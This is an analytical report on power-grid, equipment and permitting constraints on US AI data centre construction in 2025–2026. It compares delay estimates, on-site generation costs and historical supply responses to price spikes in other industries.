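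The response was weak partly because PJM held the auction less than two years before the plants have to be available, which is too late to order a gas turbine. Another reason is that permission to connect does not guarantee that a plant gets built. In July 2025 PJM (2025) counted more than 46,000 megawatts of approved but unfinished projects, and named permits, supply chains and changing project economics among the reasons.

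Auction prices are a poor measure of how much data centres have strained the grid. PJM's market monitor attributed nearly half of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four capacity auctions to data centres, according to Howland (2026), in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that PJM's errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Both estimates can be right, because a flawed model costs customers far more when demand is rising and supply is tight.

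### Power plants and data centres wait in separate queues

The best-known American figures on connection delays are for power plants, and *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025) compiles them for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. According to Works in Progress, the median plant waited less than 20 months to connect in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) gives a median wait of 5.5 years for plants that opened in 2025 and 4.8 years for those that opened in the first half of 2026.

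The queue had grown partly because joining it cost little. Developers filed several requests for one project, or filed before they had customers. Whenever a developer withdrew a request, engineers might have to redo the studies of those behind it. Grid operators now ask for larger deposits and study projects in groups. Developers withdrew over 750 gigawatts of requests in 2025, according to Berkeley Lab figures reported by the American Public Power Association. PJM's queue fell from 424 gigawatts in 2023 to 31 in June 2026, but S&P Global (2026) notes that PJM had stopped taking new requests for much of that time. More than 200 gigawatts of new projects then qualified for study.

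Data centres wait in a different queue from power plants, one for large users. Some accounts mistakenly quote the five-year wait for power plants as the wait for data centres. SemiAnalysis puts the wait for data centres at seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, and the property company CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* gives more than ten in some markets. These figures are for the worst places, and nobody seems to publish a national median comparable to Berkeley Lab's for power plants.

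The size of the queue for grid connections is a poor guide to how many data centres will be built. By October 2025, data centres had applied for 143.5 gigawatts from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. By April 2026, ERCOT was assessing requests from large users for over 410 gigawatts, more than 87 per cent of it for data centres. The state's record demand is about 86 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis classes 311 gigawatts of the requests as phantom demand. After a utility in Ohio began to require financial commitments from large users, its queue shrank from more than 30 gigawatts to 13, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026).

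The two queues affect each other. If new plants cannot connect, a region runs short of generating capacity, and its utility has less power to offer new data centres. But removing speculative plants from the generation queue does not build the substations that data centres need to connect.

### How much of 2026's capacity was late?

In February 2026 Sightline Climate, a market research firm, estimated that 30 to 50 per cent of the data centre capacity due that year would not open on time. *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) counted 777 sites of more than 50 megawatts announced since 2024, totalling 190 gigawatts. About 140 of these, totalling 16 gigawatts, were due in 2026. Only 5 gigawatts were under construction, and the other 11 showed no visible progress, although such sites normally take 12 to 18 months to build. Of the capacity due in 2025, 26 per cent was delayed. Sightline attributed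 the delays to power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition. It also found that smaller and newer developers were late most often (Latitude Media, 2026).

Press reports distorted Sightline's estimate as they repeated it. The 16 gigawatts covered the whole world, but most reports from April onwards applied the forecast to about 12 gigawatts in the United States. TechRadar wrote of sites "delayed or totally cancelled", while Sightline's database listed nine cancellations.

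Sightline's numbers are also hard to reconcile with each other. If 30 to 50 per cent of the 16 gigawatts were late, between 8 and about 11 gigawatts would open in 2026. Only 5 gigawatts were under construction in February, so another 3 to 6 would have had to start after that and finish by December, much faster than Sightline's own building times allow. Either far more than half of the capacity was going to be late, or builders were already working on more than 5 gigawatts.

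SemiAnalysis argues that Sightline's data overstate delays because they follow large public announcements, which are the projects most likely to slip. One example is Data City, a 5-gigawatt campus in Texas. Its developer promised 300 megawatts for 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site. Such a project counts as late in Sightline's data, but SemiAnalysis never expected it to open in 2026. In SemiAnalysis's June reply, Knuhtsen and colleagues also wrote that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction on sites they were building for themselves.

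The firm's main evidence is that its own forecasts had changed little. Over six months, its estimate of North American capacity at the end of 2026 moved by about 1 per cent for hyperscalers' own sites and by less than 5 per cent for sites that they and others lease. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, losing 5 per cent of it is equivalent to a delay of about three weeks.

A steady forecast shows that nothing unexpected happened between December and June. Shortages may still have caused delays, since a forecast that already allowed for slow grid connections in December would not have needed revising. The comparison with Sightline's 5 gigawatts is also rough, because SemiAnalysis doesn't say how much of the hyperscalers' construction was due to finish in 2026. Its forecast can't be checked until the year is over.

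Both firms sell data, and each gains if buyers think the public numbers are unreliable. A July report from Currence, covered by several outlets, is not independent support for Sightline, because Currence is Sightline under a new name, as its founders announced in June (Zou and Taylor, *The IPO boom is back, baby!*). Patrizio's account of the report, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026), describes the same 777 projects and the same 190, 16 and 5 gigawatts. SynMax, a third data seller, which uses satellite images, also reports widespread delays in *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026), a piece aimed at investors.

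CBRE found that American data centre capacity under construction fell from 6.35 gigawatts to 5.99 during 2025, the first fall since 2020, according to Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*. Gittelsohn (2026), in *US Data Center Construction Fell Amid Permit and Power Delays*, attributed the fall to delays in getting permits and power. But capacity under construction also falls when builders finish old projects quickly, and 2025 was a record year for completions.

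There is no full count for 2026 yet. In February Sightline expected completions to beat 2025's 6 gigawatts, and in June SemiAnalysis thought deliveries were accelerating. FXStreet (2026) reported that, of the 148 gigawatts announced over two and a half years, about 12 were in operation and 20.6 were under construction in September. It gave no figure for what opened in 2026 alone. Microsoft cut its spending plan in October after outside builders delivered late, which shows that even the largest customers were waiting for some sites.

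Sightline's figures give an upper estimate of the delay. If 26 per cent of the capacity due in 2025 was late and each late site slipped by six months, the average delay across all capacity was about a month and a half. If half of 2026's capacity slips by six months, the average is three months, and if that half slips by a year, the average is six months. These delays are measured against the developers' own schedules, which were often unrealistic, and they include delays caused by bad weather and poor planning. Shortages of power and equipment alone probably account for less delay, at least up to the end of 2026.

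Later years look less certain. Opponents delayed or stopped at least 75 projects worth over $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as much as in all of 2025, according to research reported by Fortune (2026). SemiAnalysis replies that most of those projects had no equipment on order and no grid agreement, and that counties tend to ban data centres where none are being built. Maine had less than 5 megawatts planned when its legislature passed a statewide ban, which the governor vetoed. But Martucci (2026) found in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that shortages of labour and equipment, along with local opposition, threatened even projects backed by big technology companies. After the midterm elections in November, the analytics firm Orennia judged that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia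 (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*).

### Three late sites

SemiAnalysis traced the delays at three projects through company filings, permits and satellite images. It picked the projects as illustrations, so they don't show how common each cause of delay is.

| Site | Plan | Outcome | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific, Denton, Texas | Deliveries from mid-2025, later 250 MW across all sites for the same customer by the end of the year | Several buildings had no cooling units in late October 2025 | Permits, redesign, weather and construction; perhaps a transformer failure |
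| Nebius, New Jersey | 50 MW in four months, 100 MW by the end of 2025 | 25 MW at the end of 2025, 50 MW after 10–11 months | Late suppliers, then slow installation |
| Oracle, Project Jupiter, New Mexico | Operation in late 2026 | First power in 2029, on SemiAnalysis's forecast | Air permits, a gas pipeline and local opposition |

Core Scientific was preparing the Denton site for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. It reported permit problems when it expanded the site, and had to change the design after problems with Nvidia's new server racks. By mid-2025 it was blaming the delay on weather and construction. SemiAnalysis suspects that a transformer also exploded, but Core Scientific hasn't confirmed this. Even if one did, a shortage of grid equipment explains little of the delay.

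The **Nebius** site is the clearest case of late equipment. Its builder, DataOne, had never built a data centre in the United States and hoped to finish the first 50 megawatts in four months by using prefabricated parts. An executive on the project said late deliveries from a few suppliers added two months. Fitting the power and cooling systems then took longer than putting up the building, and in mid-December workers were still installing the second set of cooling units. Late deliveries account for about a third of the six or seven months lost. The site was late only against its own plan, since ten or eleven months is still very fast for the industry.

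**Project Jupiter** had permit problems. Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure planned to power it with two on-site gas plants, each just below the pollution level at which stricter federal rules apply. State regulators found that one plant could emit 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, not the 249 requested, and sent the applications back. They later ordered a public hearing after over 7,000 comments. Turbine supply was also uncertain, and the application listed two models "depending on availability for purchase". In April 2026 Oracle replaced the turbines in its plan with fuel cells, which pollute much less but still run on gas.

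The remaining obstacle was the pipeline. The state refused to let it cross public land, and federal regulators objected that the builder lacked clearance from the state's historic preservation office. In May the regulators opened a full review, which ruled out the August date in the gas contract. In June Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. Spending more on turbines or transformers would not have helped, because the pipeline lacked permission to go ahead.

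A delay caused purely by the grid looks more like the one at NEXTDC, an Australian data centre company that had customers but lacked a power line to one of its sites. It removed about A$140 million of contracts from its forecast for the 2027 financial year when work on the line stalled, according to Second Order's *AI Data Centers Stack* (2026).

### Did chips ever wait for power?

In October 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company could end up with chips in stock that it couldn't plug in. He said its problem was now a lack of finished buildings close to power, rather than the supply of chips. This is good evidence that some chips sat unused, since Nadella had no obvious reason to publicise the problem. He didn't say how many chips were affected, and he was describing a shortage of buildings as much as of electricity.

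Nobody publishes how many chips sit in warehouses. Epoch AI estimates both chips sold and chips in operation, but these estimates can't show how many chips are waiting to be installed, because the researchers assumed the delay between sale and operation. If the world's stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents during 2025, buyers received about 13 million that year. A standard rack of 72 Blackwell chips does the work of about 180 H100s and uses over 100 kilowatts, so by a rough estimate, 13 million H100-equivalents need at least 7 gigawatts before cooling.

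That is more than the nearly 6 gigawatts that Sightline saw completed. The difference doesn't prove that chips stood idle, because Sightline counts only large sites announced since 2024, and owners also put chips into older or smaller buildings and replace worn-out servers. But it leaves little spare capacity, so it would not be surprising if some chips had to wait.

By 2026 some buyers, including OpenAI, were limited by the supply of chips and no longer by power, and Microsoft was putting new chips into use much faster. A shortage of either chips or powered buildings could explain rising chip rents, since both reduce the number of chips that customers can use.

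Counting idle chips would also miss part of the effect of power shortages, because companies that expect to lack power order fewer chips, as CNAS describes.

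## Can builders get round the grid by paying more?

Many data centre developers now build their own power plants instead of waiting for a grid connection. Power made on site usually costs more, but electricity is such a small part of the cost of AI computing that a large buyer loses far more by waiting. But some of what a plant needs is hard to buy, and problems with permits or pipelines, or the lack of a customer, have held up several large projects. On-site plants will supply only about 3 gigawatts of American computing capacity by the end of 2026.

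### How a data centre makes its own power

Behind-the-meter power is generated on the customer's side of the electricity meter, which sits where a site's wires join the grid. Most projects burn natural gas, which arrives by pipeline and fuels dozens or hundreds of generators. Transformers and switchgear then deliver the electricity to the servers. The developer avoids the utility's studies and new lines but still has to find scarce electrical equipment.

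Gas turbines burn gas in compressed air and use the hot exhaust to spin blades. Many of the turbines data centres buy are adapted jet engines. Gas engines push pistons, as a car engine does, and some of the larger ones come from companies that make ship engines. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction. They still emit carbon dioxide, but because there is no flame they emit very little of the nitrogen oxides that cause smog. The costs and waiting times below come from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, a SemiAnalysis article by Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025).

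| Equipment | Cost per kilowatt | Lead time | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbines | $1,500–2,000 | 12–36 months | from 2–4 weeks |
| Gas engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | up to 10 months for large ones |
| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | not given | weeks |

Utilities prefer much larger turbines, which waste less gas but take about two years to install. By September 2026, the earliest free delivery slots for turbines were after 2030, according to SemiAnalysis's *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). Data centre developers then turned to gas engines, which few utilities want. SemiAnalysis counted 12 manufacturers with large data centre orders for on-site power in December 2025 and 22 by September. One of them, Boom Supersonic, is developing a passenger jet and had never sold a power generator before.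 The engine maker INNIO plans to raise its output from 3.5 gigawatts a year in 2025 to around 10 by 2030. The turbine maker GE Vernova is aiming for 24 gigawatts a year, which would only return it to its 2007 to 2016 level.

An on-site plant needs spare generators because it has no other power stations to draw on when a generator fails. A 200-megawatt site might install 26 engines of 11 megawatts each, run 23 of them at about 80 per cent of full power and keep three in reserve. A campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will have 2.3 gigawatts of engines for 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment. Most of the difference covers cooling on the hottest days, and the rest is spare capacity.

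Batteries can smooth out sudden changes in demand. Thousands of chips training one model speed up and pause together, and at xAI's Colossus 1 this made the load jump by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which wears out turbines. xAI added 150 megawatts of batteries to absorb the swings. Combined with solar panels, batteries can also replace most of the gas. In Nevada, Crusoe and Redwood Materials run a small data centre on 12 megawatts of solar panels and used car batteries, with the grid as backup.

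Most developers plan to rely on their own plants until the grid connection arrives, then keep the generators as backup. Colossus 1 started on mobile turbines in 2024 and now has a grid connection. Some developers plan to stay off the grid, including Meta at a campus in Ohio. New rules in Texas allow a mix of the two, such as a 1,000-megawatt site that never draws more than 100 megawatts from the grid and generates the rest itself.

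### How much on-site power is running

Holbrook and colleagues track 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centres, about 20 of which were placed in the second quarter of 2026. They expect about 3 gigawatts of computing capacity to be running on such power by the end of the year. The grid supplied American data centres with about 64 gigawatts in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026), so on-site plants would provide roughly a twentieth as much.

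The research firm Cleanview gives a higher number. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) reports Cleanview's count as 4.9 gigawatts operating, 15.8 under construction and over 115 planned. But Cleanview counts generator capacity, while SemiAnalysis counts the computing equipment the generators serve. At the Shackelford County ratio of 2.3 gigawatts of generators to 1.4 of computing, 4.9 gigawatts of generators would support about 3 gigawatts of computing, so the two firms roughly agree.

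Cleanview's figures for construction are harder to reconcile. In *Bypassing the Grid*, published in June, its founder, Thomas, put operating capacity at about 2 gigawatts and capacity under construction at 1.2 per cent of the 90 gigawatts then announced, or about 1.1 gigawatts. In *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, published in October, Thomas (2026) wrote that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled since June, which would make it about 4 gigawatts, not 15.8. Cleanview rebuilt its tracker between the two reports and probably now counts plants that it missed in June.

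Announced totals are a poor guide to what developers will build. Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit, counted 189 gigawatts of gas power planned on site for data centres by mid-2026, twice Cleanview's figure for the same time, according to Human Progress. The risk firm Occam Edge counted only 12 projects, totalling 10.6 gigawatts, that would rely mainly on their own power. Historically, about 30 per cent of proposed American gas plants have reached operation. At that rate, about 35 of Cleanview's 115 gigawatts would do so.

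Firm orders are better evidence because buyers have to pay for them, but a buyer with a binding order for an engine may still have no site for it. SemiAnalysis reports that some buyers ordered turbines with no site in mind, and that turbines from failed projects are being resold.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a one-gigawatt site costs $35 billion and lasts five years. Its owner would not have built it without expecting to earn that money back, so a year's use must be worth at least $7 billion. If the site's power plant normally costs $5 billion, paying double for a faster one is worthwhile when it saves more than

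$5 billion ÷ $7 billion a year = 0.71 years, or about nine months.

The $35 billion is the brokerage Bernstein's estimate, reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), which also gives Nvidia's figure of $50 to $60 billion. Epoch AI puts the cost at $44 billion, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. The buildings and power equipment should last much longer than the computing hardware. If they last 15 years and the hardware lasts five, a year's use must be worth about $7 billion on Epoch AI's figures and $5 billion on Bernstein's. The break-even delay is then 9 to 12 months.

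The $5 billion estimate for the plant comes from Holbrook and colleagues. At the equipment prices in the table above, and with as many spares as at Shackelford County, engines would cost about $3 billion and fuel cells $5 to $6.5 billion. Those prices have since risen, and a plant may also need batteries, so $5 billion is reasonable.

Other ways of valuing a year's use put the break-even point much earlier.

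| Measure of a year's use of one gigawatt | Value | Time saved that justifies an extra $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the site, spread over its life | $5–7 billion | 9–12 months |
| Revenue from renting out the chips, late 2025 | $10–12 billion | 5–6 months |
| H100 chips at $2.40 an hour | $16 billion | 4 months |
| Selling access to the best AI models, after running costs | $90 billion | 20 days |

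The last row uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that a gigawatt can earn $100 billion a year at a gross margin above 90 per cent. This estimate can only apply to computing that serves paying customers, but AI companies use much of theirs for research and training.

These figures apply only if the chips would otherwise sit idle. A company that learns of the delay early can order its chips later, as Microsoft says it can, and then loses only the profit. With rental revenue of $10 to $12 billion and costs of $7 billion, that profit is $3 to $5 billion, so doubling the price of the plant pays off only if it saves 12 to 20 months.

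Even that is less than many builders expect to save. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically want on-site power in 2027 or 2028, while dates for grid connections often slip towards 2030. Utilities also miss promised dates, usually without penalty. If on-site power saves three years, each worth $7 billion, a builder could pay five times the usual price for the plant and still gain more than it spent.

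Buyers pay far less than that. In the clearest public case, a buyer took over another customer's place in a turbine maker's queue for 16 per cent above the contract price, or 46 per cent once all costs are included. The place should have sold for far more if a turbine were all a builder lacked to get a data centre running. The small premium suggests that engines and fuel cells are good substitutes for turbines, and that many builders also lack something else they need.

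### Electricity's share of the cost of compute

A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. The table compares the electricity bill with the $7 billion a year that the site itself costs. The electricity prices come from *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026), and the prices for on-site power include the cost of the power plant.

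| Source of power | Price per kilowatt-hour | Yearly bill | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Houston | 5.5¢ | $0.5 billion | 6% |
| Large on-site gas plant, Colorado | about 10–15¢ | $0.9–1.3 billion | 11–16% |
| Grid, south-eastern California | 18.5¢ | $1.6 billion | 19% |
| On-site solar and batteries, West Texas | 27¢ | $2.4 billion | 25% |

If the price of grid power in Houston doubled, computing there would cost about 6 per cent more. With a demand elasticity of 1, customers would use about 6 per cent less, which is equivalent to a delay of three or four weeks. Moving from the Houston grid to solar and batteries would raise the cost of computing by 25 per cent, equivalent to a delay of about three months. Both delays are much shorter than the wait for a grid connection.

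### A comparison across the United States

Newkirk and colleagues tested the trade-off between cost and speed at over 4,000 locations. They modelled a site with 100,000 H100s, which needs about 131 megawatts, and compared powering it from the grid, from an on-site gas plant, or from solar panels and batteries. For each option they found the cheapest design that could run the site in at least 99 per cent of hours, then added the rent lost while the site waited for power, at $2.40 per chip-hour.

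Leaving an H100 idle for a year costs about $21,000 in lost rent. Paying 27 cents per kilowatt-hour for power instead of 5.5 cents adds at most $2,500 a year per chip, so a year's delay costs as much as eight or nine years of the extra spending on power.

The grid was almost always the cheapest source of power until the researchers counted delay. Solar and batteries were then cheapest in 85 per cent of locations and the grid in the other 15. The researchers assumed that a solar site takes two years to build, a gas plant almost four, and a grid connection two and a half to five. If a gas plant takes only three years, solar is cheapest in about 55 per cent of locations, gas in 35 and the grid in 9.

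Developers are mostly choosing gas. One reason their choice differs from the study's findings is that the only gas generators it modelled were turbines, with a three-year wait for delivery, while many developers are buying engines that arrive in 15 to 24 months. *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions* (Hausfather, 2026) cites Cleanview figures showing that engines are planned for about a third of off-grid data centres. The study also assumes that developers can easily get hundreds or thousands of acres for solar panels, and that the equipment for sending solar power to the chips as direct current works at full scale, though some of it is not yet on the market.

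The finding that speed matters more than the price of power is more robust than the ranking of solar over gas, but it depends on two generous assumptions. The study takes its grid waits from the queue for power plants because better data on data centres was lacking, and it counts all the lost rent even for chips that the company could have bought later. At a lower value of $1.61 per chip-hour, solar and the grid cost the same in the median location. The grid was still the best option where it connects quickly and power is cheap, as in East Texas and Georgia.

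### Accepting more time without power

Data centre owners used to aim for 99.999 per cent availability, or about five minutes without power a year. The American grid averages 99.93 per cent, or about six hours without power a year, so owners added batteries and diesel generators. An on-site plant must have a lot of spare equipment to match such figures, and AI companies have decided they don't need that much reliability.

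Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of the AI data centres Meta builds for itself aim to have power only 99 per cent of the time, which allows 88 hours without it a year, and have no backup generators. Microsoft chose a site near Atlanta for its reliable grid supply and left out backup generation for the AI chips there.

Backup generators for a gigawatt site cost about $1 billion. If the site is connected to the grid and would otherwise lose six hours a year, they save about $5 million of use a year, assuming a full year's use is worth $7 billion. Newkirk and colleagues calculate that raising availability from 90 to 99 per cent is worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, because it recovers 9 per cent of the rent on a chip that uses about one kilowatt. Raising it further to 99.9 per cent is worth a tenth as much, and on-site solar could not provide that increase at that price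 in any location they studied.

This arithmetic counts only lost hours. An outage can also interrupt a training run or cut off customers, and a few long failures do more harm than many short ones. OpenAI's Abilene site reportedly went offline for days at a time because of faulty power and cooling equipment (Axios, *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*, 2026). There is still little evidence on how reliably on-site plants run, since xAI owned about three-quarters of the on-site capacity operating in June.

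### Cutting use at peak hours

A data centre that can do without grid power for a few hours a year could also ask for less grid capacity. Suppose a region can supply 100 gigawatts. Its customers use nearly all of that on the hottest afternoons, but they use less than 95 gigawatts in all but 50 hours of the year. The region has no room for another 5 gigawatts of data centres that always run, but it could connect them right away if they agreed to cut their grid use in those 50 hours by pausing work, moving it elsewhere or switching to batteries and generators.

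Fifty hours of use, or 0.6 per cent of a year, is worth about $40 million at a one-gigawatt site. Waiting a year for new power lines costs such a site $7 billion, 175 times as much.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think that the American grid could take "tens of GWs" more load this way, but not soon, because the contracts and rules are not in place. CSIS's *Power Access for AI*, by Arushi Sharma Frank, identifies the main obstacle as grid planners' assumption that every large customer will draw its full load at the worst moment. Planners won't count on a promise to cut back that they can't verify. Sharma Frank proposes faster connections for data centres that make binding, measurable commitments to reduce their load. She also advises Emerald AI, which sells software for managing such reductions.

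Trials have been small so far. The Electric Power Research Institute has brought together Google, Oracle, Nvidia and several utilities to test ways of delaying computing work when the grid is under stress. Verrus, a data centre company, has worked with a government laboratory to show that it can cut power use quickly at a 70-megawatt test site, but the test did not use AI chips.

Texas has gone furthest in writing this idea into its rules. Since July 2026, a large customer can connect at full size if it lets the grid operator cut its power use, for instance from 150 megawatts to 100, when power lines are overloaded. That limit rises as the state builds new lines.

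### What money cannot speed up

Air permits are the most common obstacle for on-site gas. In most areas, a plant that could emit 250 tons of any one pollutant in a year faces a full review, which can add years. At a typical emission rate for well-controlled equipment, a plant reaches that threshold by running about 259 megawatts all year. In Dallas and Houston, where the air fails federal standards, the threshold for nitrogen oxides is 25 tons, which a plant reaches at about 26 megawatts. Even in states that issue permits quickly, getting one can take a year or more.

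Builders can get round some of this by choosing where to build. xAI put Colossus 2 in Tennessee and its power plant just across the border in Mississippi, which let the turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit. Opponents are challenging this arrangement in federal court. Builders can also pay for cleaner equipment. Fuel cells cost about twice as much per kilowatt as engines, but Texas approved a 560-megawatt fuel-cell plant in less than four weeks for a fee of $900. Nobody has yet run fuel cells near the scale of the largest planned sites.

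**Gas pipelines** cost little compared with the data centre. One Texas developer has budgeted $120 million for 31 miles, a third of one per cent of the cost of a $35 billion site. Developers in Texas can often build their own pipelines, but a private pipeline company can't force landowners to let it through, so one refusal can mean a new route. Approvals take longer elsewhere. A 13-mile pipeline for the plants that will supply Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana takes 19 months from the federal application to the first gas.

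The whole industry is short of **skilled workers**. SemiAnalysis expects American data centre projects to be 288,000 workers short in 2027. Large gas plants need boilermakers, and the United States has only 10,200. Gas engines don't, but they need electricians, as do the data centres they power. Higher wages mostly move electricians from one project to another, but companies can cut on-site work by about 63 per cent by assembling more of the equipment in factories.

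**Finance** stops developers that have no tenant. A developer could once secure a grid connection for a few million dollars and then look for a customer. An on-site plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt, and lenders want a signed customer first. Customers want a credible completion date, which the developer can't offer until it pays deposits on the equipment. Fermi America announced what it called the world's largest private power grid in Texas, but satellite images showed no noticeable construction for months because the company had no tenant, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. The financing problem hardly affects the largest companies. Microsoft signed up for more than 5 gigawatts of on-site power in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

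**Local opposition** may be stronger against on-site plants because they produce noise and exhaust fumes. In July 2026 the turbines at an off-grid data centre in Virginia failed for 24 hours, which is well within what a 99 per cent reliability target allows. But the site ran on diesel generators during a spell of wildfire smoke, neighbours complained of burning lungs, and a local official called for new laws.

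These obstacles vary far more from place to place than the wait for the grid does, and a builder with money can choose where to build. Five states have 83 per cent of the planned on-site capacity, with Texas far ahead. Quartz (2026) reports that xAI's Colossus 2 was on course to reach a gigawatt in 12 months, the fastest of the five sites of that size due in 2026. A more typical project might take about two years if the builder orders engines and seeks a permit at the same time.

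Delays will push many projects past that. In June, Cleanview expected 5 to 13 gigawatts of on-site power to be running by the end of 2027, with the low end likely if many projects had trouble getting permits. But a project delayed by a year can still start before a grid connection that slips to 2030. The state's highest court paused Project Jupiter's air permit, but a few weeks later, in September, SemiAnalysis still estimated that gas could arrive in spring 2027 and the plant could reach full power in mid-2028.

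## How quickly has supply responded to price spikes in other industries?

In most earlier price spikes, producers added little output in the first year. The large increases came several years later, often when demand was already weakening, and prices then collapsed. Supply grew faster where factories were already idle or where a government paid for new ones. Compared with these earlier cases, TSMC has expanded packaging unusually quickly, while memory and gas turbines resemble the slow cases.

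| Episode | Price rise | How output grew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US gas power plants, 1998–2004 | Hard to measure, since makers negotiated each turbine sale | New capacity peaked in 2002, about four years into the boom | Turbine orders collapsed and new plants stood idle much of the time |
| Polysilicon, 2003–2013 | 2- to 3-fold in contracts by 2006, 20-fold on the spot market by 2008 | Not quite doubled in four years, then tripled in two | Spot price fell 88% in 15 months |
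| US shale oil, 2003–2016 | From about $30 to $100 a barrel | US crude output nearly doubled between 2008 and 2015 | Price fell by more than two-thirds |
| Ordinary computer memory, 2016–2019 | About 3-fold in two years | About 20% a year | Price more than halved within a year |
| Chip shortage, 2020–2022 | 10–20% at TSMC, far more from brokers | Little room to grow, as factories were nearly full | Glut of memory, PC and phone chips |
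| US military aircraft, 1940–1944 | Government orders mattered more than price | 3-fold in the first year, 16-fold in four | Mass cancellations when the war ended |

### Gas turbines and polysilicon

In the 1990s, many US states began to let independent companies build power plants and sell electricity at market prices. Most chose gas plants, which the US Energy Information Administration's *Recent mix of electric generating capacity additions more diverse* (2011) describes as cheap, quick to build and easy to site. North American output of gas turbines rose from about 20 machines in 1996 to about 600 in 2000, according to Forecast International's *The Gas Turbine-Powered Electrical Power Generation Market*. Output was unusually low in 1996, so the increase overstates how fast a busy industry could have grown.

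The power plants came later than the turbines. Companies added a record 58 gigawatts of capacity of all kinds in 2002 and another 48 gigawatts in 2003, according to EIA's *Slower Growth for U.S. Electricity Generation in 2003*. Power Magazine's *Generator Maintenance* reports 196.5 gigawatts of new gas capacity between 2000 and 2005, more than six times the amount added in the previous six years.

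According to Sansom and Schaal in *Why it happened?*, in 2001 developers planned to add 380 gigawatts of power plants to the roughly 750 already running. Demand was growing by 2 to 3 per cent a year, so the plans would have covered 14 to 21 years of growth. In October 2001 American regulators announced an investigation of Enron, a large energy trader, and within six months developers had dropped nearly a quarter of the planned capacity. Platt, in *Boom-Bust and Financial Pressures in the Energy Industries*, also blames the cancellations on high gas prices, saturated markets in Texas and New England, and lenders who withdrew credit.

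The fall affected turbine makers almost at once. By December 2001 GE's 20 largest customers, who made up 70 per cent of demand, had asked to reschedule deliveries, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GE foresees turbine order slowdown in 2003* (2001). The following July GE (2002) forecast that American turbine orders and shipments would fall by at least 80 per cent in two years, and cut 2,500 jobs. The most efficient new gas plants were designed to run 50 to 70 per cent of the time, but in 2003 they ran about 34 per cent of the time.

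The second boom was in polysilicon, the highly purified silicon used to make solar cells and computer chips. It began in 2004, when Germany raised its subsidy for solar electricity and demand for panels jumped. Polysilicon had cost $24 per kilogram in 2003. By 2006 buyers were paying $50 to $80 in contracts of up to ten years and as much as $330 on the spot market, according to Sun & Wind Energy's *Full steam ahead* (2006). The spot price peaked at $475 in April 2008.

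Polysilicon makers could produce about 29,000 tonnes a year at the end of 2004 and planned to reach about 41,000 by the end of 2007. PV Tech's *THT Research predicts Chinese polysilicon output to reach 2,000 tons in 2008* gives a forecast of 51,000 tonnes for 2008. The United States made 37,713 tonnes in 2010, about a quarter of the world's supply, according to Greentech Media's *US Solar Stat of the Week*, which puts the world total at roughly 150,000. The spot price had already crashed to $55 by July 2009, according to Bernreuter Research's *The crash of the polysilicon price was merely a matter of time*, so most of the new supply arrived after the crash.

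The solar industry kept growing through the polysilicon shortage. World production of solar cells rose by 40 to 80 per cent a year throughout the 2000s, according to *Quo Vadis photovoltaics 2011* (Jäger-Waldau, 2011), while polysilicon capacity grew by about 12 per cent a year. Solar companies outbid chipmakers, some of which sold silicon from their own stocks because the price was so high. Cell makers also used less silicon per watt, and thin-film panels, which need little or no polysilicon, grew from 6 per cent of production in 2005 to 16–20 per cent in 2010. AI chip designers likewise outbid phone makers for wafers, and Nvidia may put less memory in each chip. The solar industry had more room to grow this way, because it started out using less silicon than the chip industry.

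### Oil, memory and the chip shortage of 2020–22

Oil companies had known for decades that shale, a dense rock, held oil, and then high prices and better drilling methods made it profitable to extract. American crude output rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to over 9 million in 2015. The oil price fell below $30 a barrel in early 2016, partly because Saudi Arabia and its partners chose to keep pumping. By 2017 shale supplied half of American crude output, according to Bjornland, Nordvik and Rohrer (2019).

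The memory cycle of the 2010s looks much like today's on a smaller scale. Three companies made nearly all DRAM then too. The contract price of DRAM roughly tripled between mid-2016 and the autumn of 2018, but output grew by about 20 per cent a year, no faster than before. When cloud companies paused their purchases in late 2018, the price more than halved within a year.

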